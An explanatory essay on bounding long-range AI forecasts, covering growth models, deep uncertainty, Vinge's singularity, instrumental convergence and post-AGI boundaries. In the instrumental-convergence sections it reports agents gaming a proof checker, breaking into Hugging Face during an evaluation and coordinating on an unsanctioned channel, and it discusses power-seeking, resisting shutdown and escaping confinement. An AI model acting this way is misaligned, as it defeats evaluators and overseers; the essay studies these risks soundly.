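# Bounding long-range AI scenarios when the key variable lies beyond current models

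## Forecasts whose main driver is outside the model

Long-range AI scenarios describe how artificial intelligence, and the economies and governments that come to depend on it, might develop over decades. Many extend past the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Some go on to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The forecasting models that economists and AI researchers use are built with numbers from a world in which people do most of the thinking. Analysts who look further ahead have assembled methods, many of them from climate science and public planning, for deciding what they can still say once that is no longer true.

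*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (June 2025), illustrates the difficulty. It plots US gross domestic product (GDP) per head from 1870 to 2024 and extends it to 2050 in four ways. GDP per head grew steadily over that history, by about 1.9% a year, through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the arrival of the computer, for a total increase of about 18-fold. One extension continues the trend, and another adds a modest boost from AI for ten years. The other two are labelled "Singularity: Benign" and "Singularity: Extinction". In the benign scenario, machines learn to produce everything, scarcity ends and income per head rises steeply and without limit. In the extinction scenario, machines turn on people and GDP falls to zero.

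The modest AI path stays close to the trend. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, and Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* both give its growth rate as 2.1% a year. Ten years at that rate instead of 1.9% would leave Americans about 2% richer, since (1.021/1.019)^10 is about 1.02. (In the article's own text, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth, which would make the rate 2.2% and the gap 3%.) Growth then returns to its old rate, so the gap stays about the same. Moneywise puts it at roughly $2,900 per person in 2050.

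Wynne and Derr took their 0.3 points from the bottom of a range by economists at Goldman Sachs, who put the boost at 0.3 to 3.0 points a year, with a median of 1.5. After a decade, the median would leave income about 16% above trend, and the top of the range would leave it about a third above. The uncertainty about the boost therefore matters, but it is far smaller than the gap between the two singularity lines, which span zero to infinity.

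No calculation produced those lines. Richey complains in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that they rest on no model, regression or even spreadsheet. Wynne and Derr call them hypothetical and see little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either. That is fair but less conclusive than it seems, because GDP data from 1870 to 2024 could hardly contain such evidence. The differences among the four lines depend on how very capable machines would behave and affect everyone else, and the growth arithmetic has no term for that. This is an unmodelled driver, a variable that affects the outcome more than any other but that the forecasting model cannot represent.

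Unmodelled drivers also affect much more ordinary forecasts. Most of the studies that predicted passenger numbers for the Channel Tunnel left out low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry companies would make in response. Twenty years after the tunnel opened, its traffic was still below the predicted level.

A more detailed model can include the main driver as an input without explaining it. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic's research institute, built a model that projects GDP, wages and unemployment up to 2030 from a given path of AI capabilities. With modest progress, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15% a year. The model is useful for tracing what each path would mean for workers, but the path itself is an assumption, and it accounts for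 most of the difference in growth between the two cases.

### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and bounds

The Dallas Fed chart mixes kinds of statement that are worth distinguishing. A forecast is a statement of how likely something is. A projection is a model's output under stated assumptions, with no claim that those assumptions will hold. A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, with or without a probability.

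Climate scientists rely heavily on these distinctions. In the World Bank's climate glossary, a prediction (its word for a forecast) is a probabilistic statement about future conditions, while a projection is the simulated response of the climate to an assumed course of emissions. A projection becomes a prediction when someone calls it "most likely". As arithmetic, the 2.1% line is a projection of where income ends up if AI adds the assumed amount for ten years. Wynne and Derr do something similar to calling it "most likely" when they call it the more reasonable case, which makes it a forecast, though one without a probability. The singularity lines are scenarios, with only a few sentences on how the world would get from here to there.

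A bound is a ceiling or floor that holds whatever value the unmodelled driver takes, given stated assumptions. The extinction line ends at a floor, because GDP cannot fall below zero. Informative bounds are harder to find. RAND, an American policy research organisation, tried to set an economic one by comparing a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace workers completely. Agent World grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster, and the median difference is 2.6 points. RAND treats the result as an upper bound on the economic gains because Agent World assumes that advanced AI is safe, does what people intend and reaches the whole economy, none of which anyone has shown. Some simulation runs must lie above the average, so it is not a strict ceiling. All the runs also rest on established growth theory, which is one of the things in doubt.

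### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a number used in a model, such as whether AI adds 0.3 or 3.0 points to growth. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the model's form, including which variables it should contain and how they affect one another. Widening a parameter's range does not correct errors in the model's equations.

A long-range forecast can depend heavily on the form of the growth equation. Suppose income starts at 1 in two economies. In the first, it grows exponentially, dy/dt = gy, with g at 1.9% a year. In the second, the growth rate rises in proportion to income, dy/dt = gy². Both start out growing at 1.9%. After ten years the second economy is about 2% ahead, the same gap as between the Dallas Fed's AI path and its trend. After fifty years the first has grown 2.6-fold and the second twentyfold. The second equation gives an infinite income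 before the end of year 53.

Growth that feeds on itself in this way is called hyperbolic, and the point at which it becomes infinite is a mathematical singularity. Nobody expects income to become infinite. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and expects frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape long before the singularity. It also warns that when some forces speed growth up and others slow it down, the difference between their rates is hard to measure at the start. The calculation supports this, since it would be hard to tell the two equations apart from ten years of national accounts. A century and a half of steady growth is evidence against the hyperbolic equation as a description of the past, but the feedback could still start later, when machines begin to do the research that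 makes better machines.

Much of the published disagreement about AI and growth is of this kind. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years with scenarios by economist Anton Korinek in which GDP growth reaches 18% a year. Ten years of growth at 18% would make an economy about five times as large. The comparison slightly overstates the disagreement, because Korinek's figures are scenarios rather than forecasts, but changing a single parameter would not reconcile the two. The dispute is about which work AI can automate, how much institutions will hold it back, and whether it can automate innovation itself.

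### Levels of uncertainty

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), a handbook for planners, grades uncertainty by how much information the analyst has.

| Level | What the analyst has | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One future that is clear enough, and one model | Change the inputs slightly and see what happens |
| 2 | Alternative futures, or a model with chance in it, with probabilities | Statistics and expected outcomes |
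| 3 | A few plausible futures without probabilities | Scenarios, and a policy that does acceptably in most of them |
| 4a | Many plausible futures and many candidate models | Plans that people monitor and adapt as events unfold |
| 4b | Only the knowledge that one does not know | The same, with more weight on preparing for surprise |

In their everyday examples, postal delivery is a Level 1 problem, choosing a supermarket queue is Level 2, and keeping an umbrella in the car is a sensible response to Level 3. Levels 4a and 4b are deep uncertainty, where analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. The handbook's full definition also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes, as does the one used by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

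On this scale, the Dallas Fed's trend line is a Level 1 exercise, and the Goldman Sachs range is an attempt at Level 2. The two singularity lines fit Level 4a better than Level 3, a short list of futures without probabilities, because they mark the ends of a range and leave out whatever lies between them and the trend. According to Moneywise, Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank pointed to another future missing from the chart, in which AI proves "a damp squib" and the investment boom deflates.

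People have long disagreed about whether experts should assign probabilities to such futures anyway. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) recounts how the team that wrote the panel's 2000 emissions scenarios was pressed to name a most likely path and refused. The team argued that technologies and societies react to what people expect of them, and that a probability would mislead. Critics reply that if experts don't give probabilities, everybody else will supply worse ones. That is a fair complaint about communication, but experts would still lack the knowledge they need to estimate the probabilities.

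### Where the data stop

The capabilities at issue lie a long way apart. Genewein and colleagues, whose usage of AGI and ASI matches the definitions above, set the bar for ASI very high: a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, does not count, because it is superhuman in one domain only. (Other researchers define AGI differently, which can move its expected date by decades.)

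Genewein and colleagues see four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AI systems working together, and AI that improves AI. Only the first has a past record to extrapolate from. They call forecasts that reach beyond a change of algorithmic paradigm "quite vacuous". Even on the first route, there is better evidence about past growth in inputs than about the capability those inputs produce. They estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Progress will be slow if each further step in capability takes exponentially more effective computing power, but exponential if capability rises in proportion to it. They do not think anyone can say definitively which it will be.

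A long and excellent fit justifies some trust in a model, but only for conditions like those that produced its data. In 2004 the disease researcher A. J. Tatem and colleagues drew straight lines through the winning times in the Olympic 100 metres, one for men and one for women. The women's line was falling faster, and the two crossed just before the 2156 Games, when the women's champion would finish in 8.079 seconds and the men's in 8.098. Tatem admitted to Scientific American that the exercise was purely academic, but no other model had fitted the data as well. In a reply reprinted by Calling Bullshit, a website that teaches people to spot bad quantitative arguments, Kenneth Rice pointed out that the same analysis predicts times below zero in about 2636.

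Nothing in the Olympic results would have shown Tatem's team that their straight line would eventually fail. The regression leaves out muscle and bone, and it did not need them to fit the decades of data it was based on. A confidence interval would not have helped either, since it measures the scatter around the line on the assumption that the line is right. Rice needed no theory of sprinting to show that the line must fail somewhere, because no race can take less than zero seconds, but this limit did not show where it would fail.

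US growth is a harder case than sprinting, because there is good evidence that its trend survives powerful technologies which people invent, build and operate. Wynne and Derr point out that people thought electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer at least as important in their day as AI seems now, yet growth stayed close to the 1.9% line. Throughout those 150 years, however, ideas came from human researchers and human labour remained scarce. An AI system that could do both the research and the labour would remove conditions that held for the whole record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call AGI unprecedented and historical analogies to it of limited value. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge went further and held that at such a point the old models must be discarded. Even if Vinge overstated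 the case, a long record does not guarantee that a model will keep working. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, told Congress in October 2008 that he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works, after 40 years or more of what he called very considerable evidence that it worked exceptionally well.

Analysts studying the period after AGI therefore start by finding where their model stops representing what matters. Beyond that point, they use physics or economics to set bounds that hold however the new systems behave. Within those bounds, they build enough scenarios to cover futures that differ in kind. They also make conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some other event happens, so they can forecast wages after AGI without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive. They use sensitivity analysis to measure how much the results change when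 the assumptions change, including assumptions about the form of the model. Then they look for low-regret policies, which do not fall far short of the best available choice in any of the futures considered.

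## What can be predicted about systems more capable than people

All of these methods assume that people can say something true about a world shaped by minds more capable than their own. Vinge's argument is the best-known reason to doubt this. If it is correct, analysts may still be able to use the laws of physics to set outer limits, but they would have no basis for preferring one scenario within those limits to another.

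### Vinge's argument

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, whether in computers, in large networks, through close links between people and machines, or by biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, but the rest of his argument does not depend on the date.

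The next premise is that such minds, once they exist, will drive progress much faster than people have. Vinge supports it with an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, because they can test a change only by living with it. People can test ideas in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would have a similar advantage over people, and could use it to design still better minds.

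Vinge's next premise is that people cannot model minds so much greater than their own. He supports it more with testimony than with argument, reporting that science-fiction writers, whose job was to imagine what technology would do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He also distinguishes weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, which differs in kind. He suggests that a dog's mind could run at high speed for a thousand years without reaching a single human insight. If people cannot model the minds that decide what happens, models based on human behaviour will fail once those minds take over.

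The conclusion depends on the premise about knowledge, which is persuasive only for strong superhumanity. People have some idea of what a very fast human-like mind would do, and Vinge relies on this himself when he argues that nobody could keep such a machine confined. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years of their own time, the readers would surely find a way out. Vinge thus predicts what a superhuman mind would do by imagining a person in its place.

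*What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* restates the argument in three steps: computers reach at least human intelligence, they rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves, and the world becomes "utterly unrecognizable". But an unrecognisable world can still be partly predictable. A medieval farmer would not recognise a modern city, yet could have guessed that its inhabitants would need food and quarrel over property.

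### The 1998 exchange

Five years after Vinge's essay, the economist Robin Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* to examine the idea properly. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on an email list for two weeks in September 1998. Most of Vinge's earlier critics had doubted that machines could ever match people, but he noticed that this group complained most often about unknowability.

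The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people used "the singularity" for three separate claims: that change will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can predict what follows. The first two could be true even if the third is false. The third rules out any knowledge of the world after superintelligence, however hard people study it. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since they could not tell which actions would help. This suggests that few people really believe the claim, though it does not prove it false. Vinge himself had written that people are free to set the initial conditions, though he was unsure what the right nudge would be.

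Prediction does not require certainty. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that a future is predictable to the extent that there is reason to consider some possibilities more likely than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but there was good reason to think it very likely. By this standard, an analyst who can rule out some futures has made a prediction.

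Bostrom made three predictions. A superintelligence would colonise space, spreading at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent systems competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. The values of whoever built the systems would narrow the future to a few end states.

Bostrom called the last of these the track hypothesis. He had sketched the reasoning the year before in an email, *Attractors and Values* (Bostrom, 1997), and included it in a longer essay, *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997). He argued that as technology and understanding improve, agents get better at making the world match their desires. They also become able to change those desires to suit their higher-order desires, meaning their wishes about what to want. If influential agents hold only a few highest-level desires, the world could settle into only a few states.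 Once a civilisation is on its way to one of them, little except outside interference will divert it.

He gives a deliberately silly example in which, in every civilisation like ours, one of two religions comes to dominate. Each uses new technology to keep its followers and win converts, then turns as much of the universe as it can into whatever it values, perhaps giant centrifuges spinning trillions of inscriptions in praise of its god. A forecaster could list the two possible end states without knowing which religion would win or when.

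Bostrom listed candidate outcomes for the real world "out of the hat", without endorsing any. They include a universe arranged for maximum pleasure, one that satisfies the average of what people now wish they wanted, one given over to reproduction, and annihilation, which could happen without anybody wanting it. The hypothesis holds only if builders succeed in giving their systems the values they intend and a few sets of values then win outright. Genewein and colleagues treat the techniques for instilling intended values as research still in progress, and rivals who cannot defeat one another may settle on a mixture of values that nobody has listed. Even a correct answer might tell people little, because, as Bostrom conceded in 1998, someone who knew that the universe would end up maximising pleasure might be unable to work out what it would look like.

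Vinge compared people trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly about anything, whereas people can, and that groups of people already understand things that no single member does. On this view, any mind above a certain threshold can grasp the general nature of other minds above that threshold, even if slowly. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this.

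Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the argument by email. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, considered the claim that people will understand superhumans no better than insects understand people. He wrote that insects probably understand nothing, but their behaviour embodies a working model of the world. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is sensible because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches thrive alongside humans. People might likewise predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour without understanding the thoughts behind it.

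The analogy is less reassuring than it sounds, because natural selection fitted insects to life among large animals over a vast number of generations, and people will have no such history with superhuman minds. A butterfly's model also omits insecticide and the ploughing of meadows, which matter a great deal to butterflies. Still, Finney showed that prediction can succeed without understanding.

By this stage Vinge was defending a much milder claim: that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he had come to find a tamer picture plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman is no deeper than a person and has extraordinarily good intuition to draw on. He also explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" for a place where a simple, smooth model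 fails and people need a more complicated one. That amounts to a prediction horizon, the date beyond which a given forecaster or model has no useful skill, and a better model might push it back. (Whether it also marks the start of a new historical period is a separate question.)

Hanson gave up looking for a stronger claim and wrote that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do. That is a little harsh. Even the mild claim, though hard to test, is a reason not to rely too heavily on electricity or the computer as precedents.

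### Predicting the winner without the moves

A chess novice cannot predict a much stronger player's moves but can predict who will win. Writers on AI safety call this Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable, we become less confident about what it will do and more confident about what it will achieve.

IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up foreseeing its moves to build a machine that played better than they did, though they still knew that it would try to win.

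A novice's prediction that Deep Blue will win at chess doesn't depend on predicting its moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the novice, unable to tell which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. A second program picks its moves at random, using the novice's probabilities on every turn. The novice's predictions for any single turn are then the same for both opponents, but over a whole game the novice should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against the random program. This is because Deep Blue plays the move its calculations rate highest. If that move looks bad to the novice, the novice has probably missed its point, whereas a bad-looking move by the random program probably is bad.

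Chess ratings let us predict results without predicting moves. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. But the ratings come from past games, and nobody will have a comparable record for the first system of a new kind.

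These forecasts also require knowing the system's goal. A grandmaster who wants to lose to a novice will lose. A more skilled player is more likely to get the result they want, so a forecaster who is sure that a system is very capable but unsure of its goal should expect a wider range of outcomes than for a weak system.

These predictions also need a known domain, because the domain determines what a system can do and what counts as success. Noughts and crosses is simple enough for people to play perfectly, so a superhuman player can only draw against them. In richer domains, the goal may be impossible. Genewein and colleagues think that nobody can say today whether ASI could cure all kinds of disease or unlock fusion power, so knowing that a system was trying to do these things would not be enough to predict that it would succeed. Arbital adds that every game-playing computer is also part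 of the real world, so it may have options that the game's rules don't include. For example, a machine that turned its circuits into a radio and reached the internet could pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

Something like this has already happened in mathematics, which looks about as closed a domain as chess. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and others copied the trick. A forecaster would have been right to expect the agents to get their work past the checker, but wrong to expect proofs of the original conjectures.

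Even when a system's goal and domain are clear, people can predict only that it will achieve the goal, not the side effects, which are largely what long-range forecasts are about. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century, who would lack the physics to see that it would cool a house. If they knew its purpose and trusted its makers, they could still predict a cooler house, but not the demand for electricity or the damage that some refrigerants did to the ozone layer.

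Competition between capable systems makes outcomes harder to predict. The Elo formula gives two equally rated players an expected score of 0.5 each, so a novice can no longer predict the winner. Unlike chess players, rivals in an arms race can all end up worse off than if they had held back. Vinge imagined two states, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence wins for good. They spy on each other with steadily improving technology and take very big risks in the final hours. A forecaster could know that both states want to win and still be unable to predict whether either will survive.

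Bostrom's appeal to economic rationality works better for populations than for individuals. If AI systems that use resources well gain ground on those that waste them, the efficient systems will eventually predominate, whatever any single designer intended. Genewein and colleagues discuss a similar argument that rivalry between states favours those that adopt powerful technologies regardless of the effect on human welfare. But the argument about AI systems applies only if they compete, and Bostrom suspected that there might be only one dominant system.

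### Instrumental convergence

When forecasters don't know a system's final goals, they can ask which means would serve almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that such means exist. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists self-preservation, protection of current goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, a system whose only aim is to calculate digits of π could calculate more of them with more hardware, and would stop if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal. It therefore has a reason to gather resources and remove threats, although neither is part of its goal.

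The argument is simplest when one position leaves open every option that another does, plus some extra ones. If the set of options B contains the set A, then max u(x) over B is at least as large as max u(x) over A for every utility function u, where u scores how much the agent wants each outcome. So no agent does worse with B, whatever it wants, if we ignore the time, resources and risk involved in getting there.

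Real choices seldom nest like this. An agent choosing between a data centre and a seat in parliament gives up some options either way, and which choice brings more power depends on what the agent wants to do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) analyses the thesis with formal decision theory and finds at least some truth in it. But the thesis may have limited predictive value, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. Tarsney thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense, since control over nearly everything comes close to including every other option. It also means the thesis is most useful where a mistake would do the most harm.

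Another objection is that even if power is useful, it doesn't follow that agents will seek it. Bostrom argued that because certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and rejects the inference from the first to the second. A billion dollars would help most people get most of what they want, yet few people organise their lives around getting it, because the attempt would require too many sacrifices, would probably fail, or would conflict with other things they care about. Nielsen made a similar point in 1998 by observing that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president.

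Defenders of the thesis can reply that the drawbacks of taking power and the risk of failure shrink as capability grows. That is a good answer to the first two reasons for holding back but not to the third, because a system that cares about leaving people in charge will not take power merely because the drawbacks are small. How often training produces such systems is an empirical question.

The thesis also assumes agents whose goals extend into the future. Genewein and colleagues describe two designs that might avoid some of the predicted behaviour: "oracles", which only answer questions, and "myopic" systems, which optimise for immediate or short-term rewards. Neither is fully exempt from the thesis. An oracle that aims to minimise its future errors has an incentive to make the world, or its users' questions, more predictable. Human oversight is also slow and expensive, so developers have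 a commercial reason to build systems that act on their own.

Evidence from current models is mixed. Genewein and colleagues report a recurring pattern in groups of AI agents that have a goal, an automated evaluator and plenty of computing power. When standard approaches fail, the agents often start to coordinate, sometimes through unintended communication channels, and look for other routes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

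As the thesis predicts, those agents went after access and information, both of which were useful to them. But they were all working on the same kind of evaluation, so the incident cannot show that agents with very different goals converge on the same means. It is also weak evidence about whether systems will try to preserve themselves or gain lasting power.

In the simulated conference, however, some agents began to expose the cheating as the trick with the proof checker spread. They tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. They had the same task as the cheats, and the trick would have helped them complete it, so for these agents Goal Realization did not lead to Goal Pursuit. Knowing the agents' task, their abilities and the bug would not have been enough to predict which of them would cheat.

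The predictions discussed above depend on quite different assumptions:

| What people can predict | Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The system will reach its goal, by means nobody foresees | The goal and domain are known, the goal is attainable, and the system is clearly stronger than any opposition | A misread goal, options outside the supposed domain, or an equally strong rival |
| The result of a simple game | People can work out perfect play themselves | A way for the system to act outside the game |
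| Some simple behaviour that affects people | The behaviour resembles something people have already learned to deal with | New kinds of action, with no past contact to learn from |
| The world will settle into one of a few end states | A few sets of values dominate, and builders give systems the values they intend | Mistakes in building the systems, or a lasting compromise among many values |
| Competing systems will mostly use resources efficiently | Several independent systems compete, and wasteful ones lose ground | One dominant system, or an agreement not to compete |
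| Systems will expand into space | The systems want more resources, and expansion is feasible and worth the cost | Goals that need few resources, or values that forbid expansion |
| Systems will seek resources and resist shutdown | They have long-term goals and pursue whatever means serve them | Short-term goals, high costs, or values that rule those means out |

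## Whether there is a boundary between the periods before and after AGI

Writers who make predictions about a world with very capable machines usually assume a before and an after, but they disagree about which of at least four things divides the two.

A boundary can be a prediction horizon, beyond which a forecaster or model has no skill. It can be a capability threshold, reached when some system can first do a specified set of tasks. It can also be a lasting change in growth rates, or a point of no return, after which people cannot undo some outcome, such as the loss of control over their own institutions.

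### Why the dates can differ

People have used the word "singularity" for most of these boundaries. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings from the literature. One is the prediction horizon, and another is the arrival of superintelligence, which is a capability threshold. Several concern growth. In an intelligence explosion, progress speeds up, whereas at the "inflexion point" it stops speeding up and begins to slow. Two people who both expect a singularity in 2045 could therefore expect opposite changes in the pace of progress. None of the nine is exactly a point of no return, but the closest is a "phase transition" to new forms of organisation, such as one in which machine intelligences succeed humanity.

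In Sandberg's simplest model, human intelligence stays constant at X, and machine intelligence rises along a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt. Machines overtake people at t = (X − a)/b, but their intelligence grows at the same rate b before and after. People may still perceive a sudden jump, because they are more sensitive to differences near the human level than far below it.

Growth can also change long after people acquire a new capability. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) dates the next change in the pace of productivity growth to about 1830.

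A point of no return can come before AGI. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies, even if the model is limited. A point of no return can also come decades after AGI, or never, if people keep the ability to switch systems off and change course.

A prediction horizon differs from the other three because it depends on the observer. Weather forecasts lose most of their skill after about two weeks, but the weather itself is no different after that point, and the limit moves forward by a day each day. Two observers can also have different horizons on the same date. In autumn 2026, staff at Anthropic had test results for the unreleased models that The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as the source of the company's recent acceleration, so they could see further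 ahead than anyone forecasting from public models alone. A horizon can also move closer when progress speeds up. If a forecaster can foresee ten years' worth of progress at the current rate and that rate doubles, the same skill covers only five years.

### Three schools of thought

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted discussion of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

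| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
| Event Horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
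| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds will design still smarter ones | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and superintelligence follows quickly |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts both the Event Horizon school, which denies that anyone can make such predictions, and the Intelligence Explosion school, which expects progress to depart from the earlier trend.

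The schools also imply different boundaries. An exponential curve grows by the same percentage every year, so it has no boundary where the growth rate changes, although it may cross any number of capability thresholds. Vinge's strong Event Horizon claim is about a prediction horizon and implies nothing definite about growth. Only the Intelligence Explosion school links two boundaries, because it holds that crossing a capability threshold changes growth. A scenario contradicts itself if it extends a trend line through AGI and also treats the world after AGI as unknowable.

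### Past changes in growth

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) makes the best-known historical case for a boundary. It fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Three exponential modes describe the series well: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before and multiplied world output by a few hundred.

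In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message about an earlier version of the work, Hanson put the doubling time of the modern economy at 15 years. If each growth mode doubles 100 times as fast as the one before, the doubling times would be about 1,500 years for farming, 150,000 years for hunting, and 55 days for the next mode. Hanson gave a range of one month to four years for the next mode's doubling time and suggested that the mode might begin within about 50 years.

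The pattern also suggests a date. A factor of a few hundred is eight or nine doublings, which at 15 years each take 120 to 135 years. Hanson wrote in 1998 that the current mode had lasted about a century, so its successor would be due between about 2018 and 2033. But three modes give only two transitions to learn from, and Hanson wrote that they "weakly" suggest a new mode within a century. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that this is hardly a prediction, because Hanson would still be right if growth took off in 2130, when most people who had read the forecast would be dead. The same reader preferred a more specific claim from another of Hanson's papers, in which machine intelligence raises annual growth from 4.3% to 45% and cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. That is a tenfold increase, much less than the hundredfold increase in the historical pattern.

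Other equations put the boundaries elsewhere. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post, lists successive doublings of world output since year 0. The first took about 1,000 years and the next about 600, and by 1975 a doubling took only 15. These figures can be read as a single curve that was always speeding up, with no boundary at the Industrial Revolution, though the two doublings since 1975 have taken longer, which counts against this reading. Philippon argues that productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined, grows by constant amounts rather than constant percentages, and that the amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) again found this additive pattern, and found that professional forecasts are in line with it.

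These studies measure different things, since world output depends on population as well as productivity. Even so, the number of breaks in the historical record is two, zero or three, depending on the equation used. The growth rate has certainly changed in the past, but the record is too ambiguous to show that another change is due.

A better argument starts from the causes of growth. Until now, research has depended on people, who take more than twenty years to raise and train, but anyone with enough chips could copy an AI researcher at once. Sandberg concludes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if such "mental capital" can be copied. Full automation of AI research would also change what limits progress, from the supply of talented people to computing power and the time experiments take. It is a more promising boundary than AGI in general because it gives a reason to expect old relationships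 to fail.

### Objections to a single boundary

Genewein and colleagues treat machine intelligence as a continuum that runs from today's systems through AGI to ASI and beyond. They argue that if progress keeps accelerating after AGI, the change would be better described as a series of transformations across many areas of science and technology than as a single step. They also think that much of today's cognitive work could become a cheap commodity even if the most advanced systems stopped improving. In that case, society could change profoundly without anyone building AGI.

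A continuum can still contain sharp changes. Yudkowsky compares an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement triggers r further improvements of similar size on average. If r is below 1, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − r) improvements, including itself, which is 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. Once r reaches 1, the total has no limit. So a smooth rise in r could still take the total from finite to unlimited. Nobody knows whether r will reach 1, or whether it would stay there as the easier improvements ran out. Genewein and colleagues have the stronger case against treating AGI as the point where this happens, because matching a typical person doesn't in itself make r equal 1.

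The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on different grounds. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that AGI would mark no discontinuity in what AI systems are like or in their effects, and that businesses and policymakers would have no reason to act differently if a company declared it had built AGI. The argument follows from the view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which separates advances in AI methods from the products that use them and from the speed at which people adopt those products. Economic effects depend on adoption, which is slow because organisations have to change how they work.

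This argument is persuasive for the economy as a whole but much less so for AI research. A laboratory can use a new model the day training finishes, and its staff are unusually keen to do so. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at list prices, reached $2,400 in October 2026, up 62% in a month. If AI research speeds up first and hospitals, courts and building sites follow over decades, there will be two boundaries with a long gap between them.

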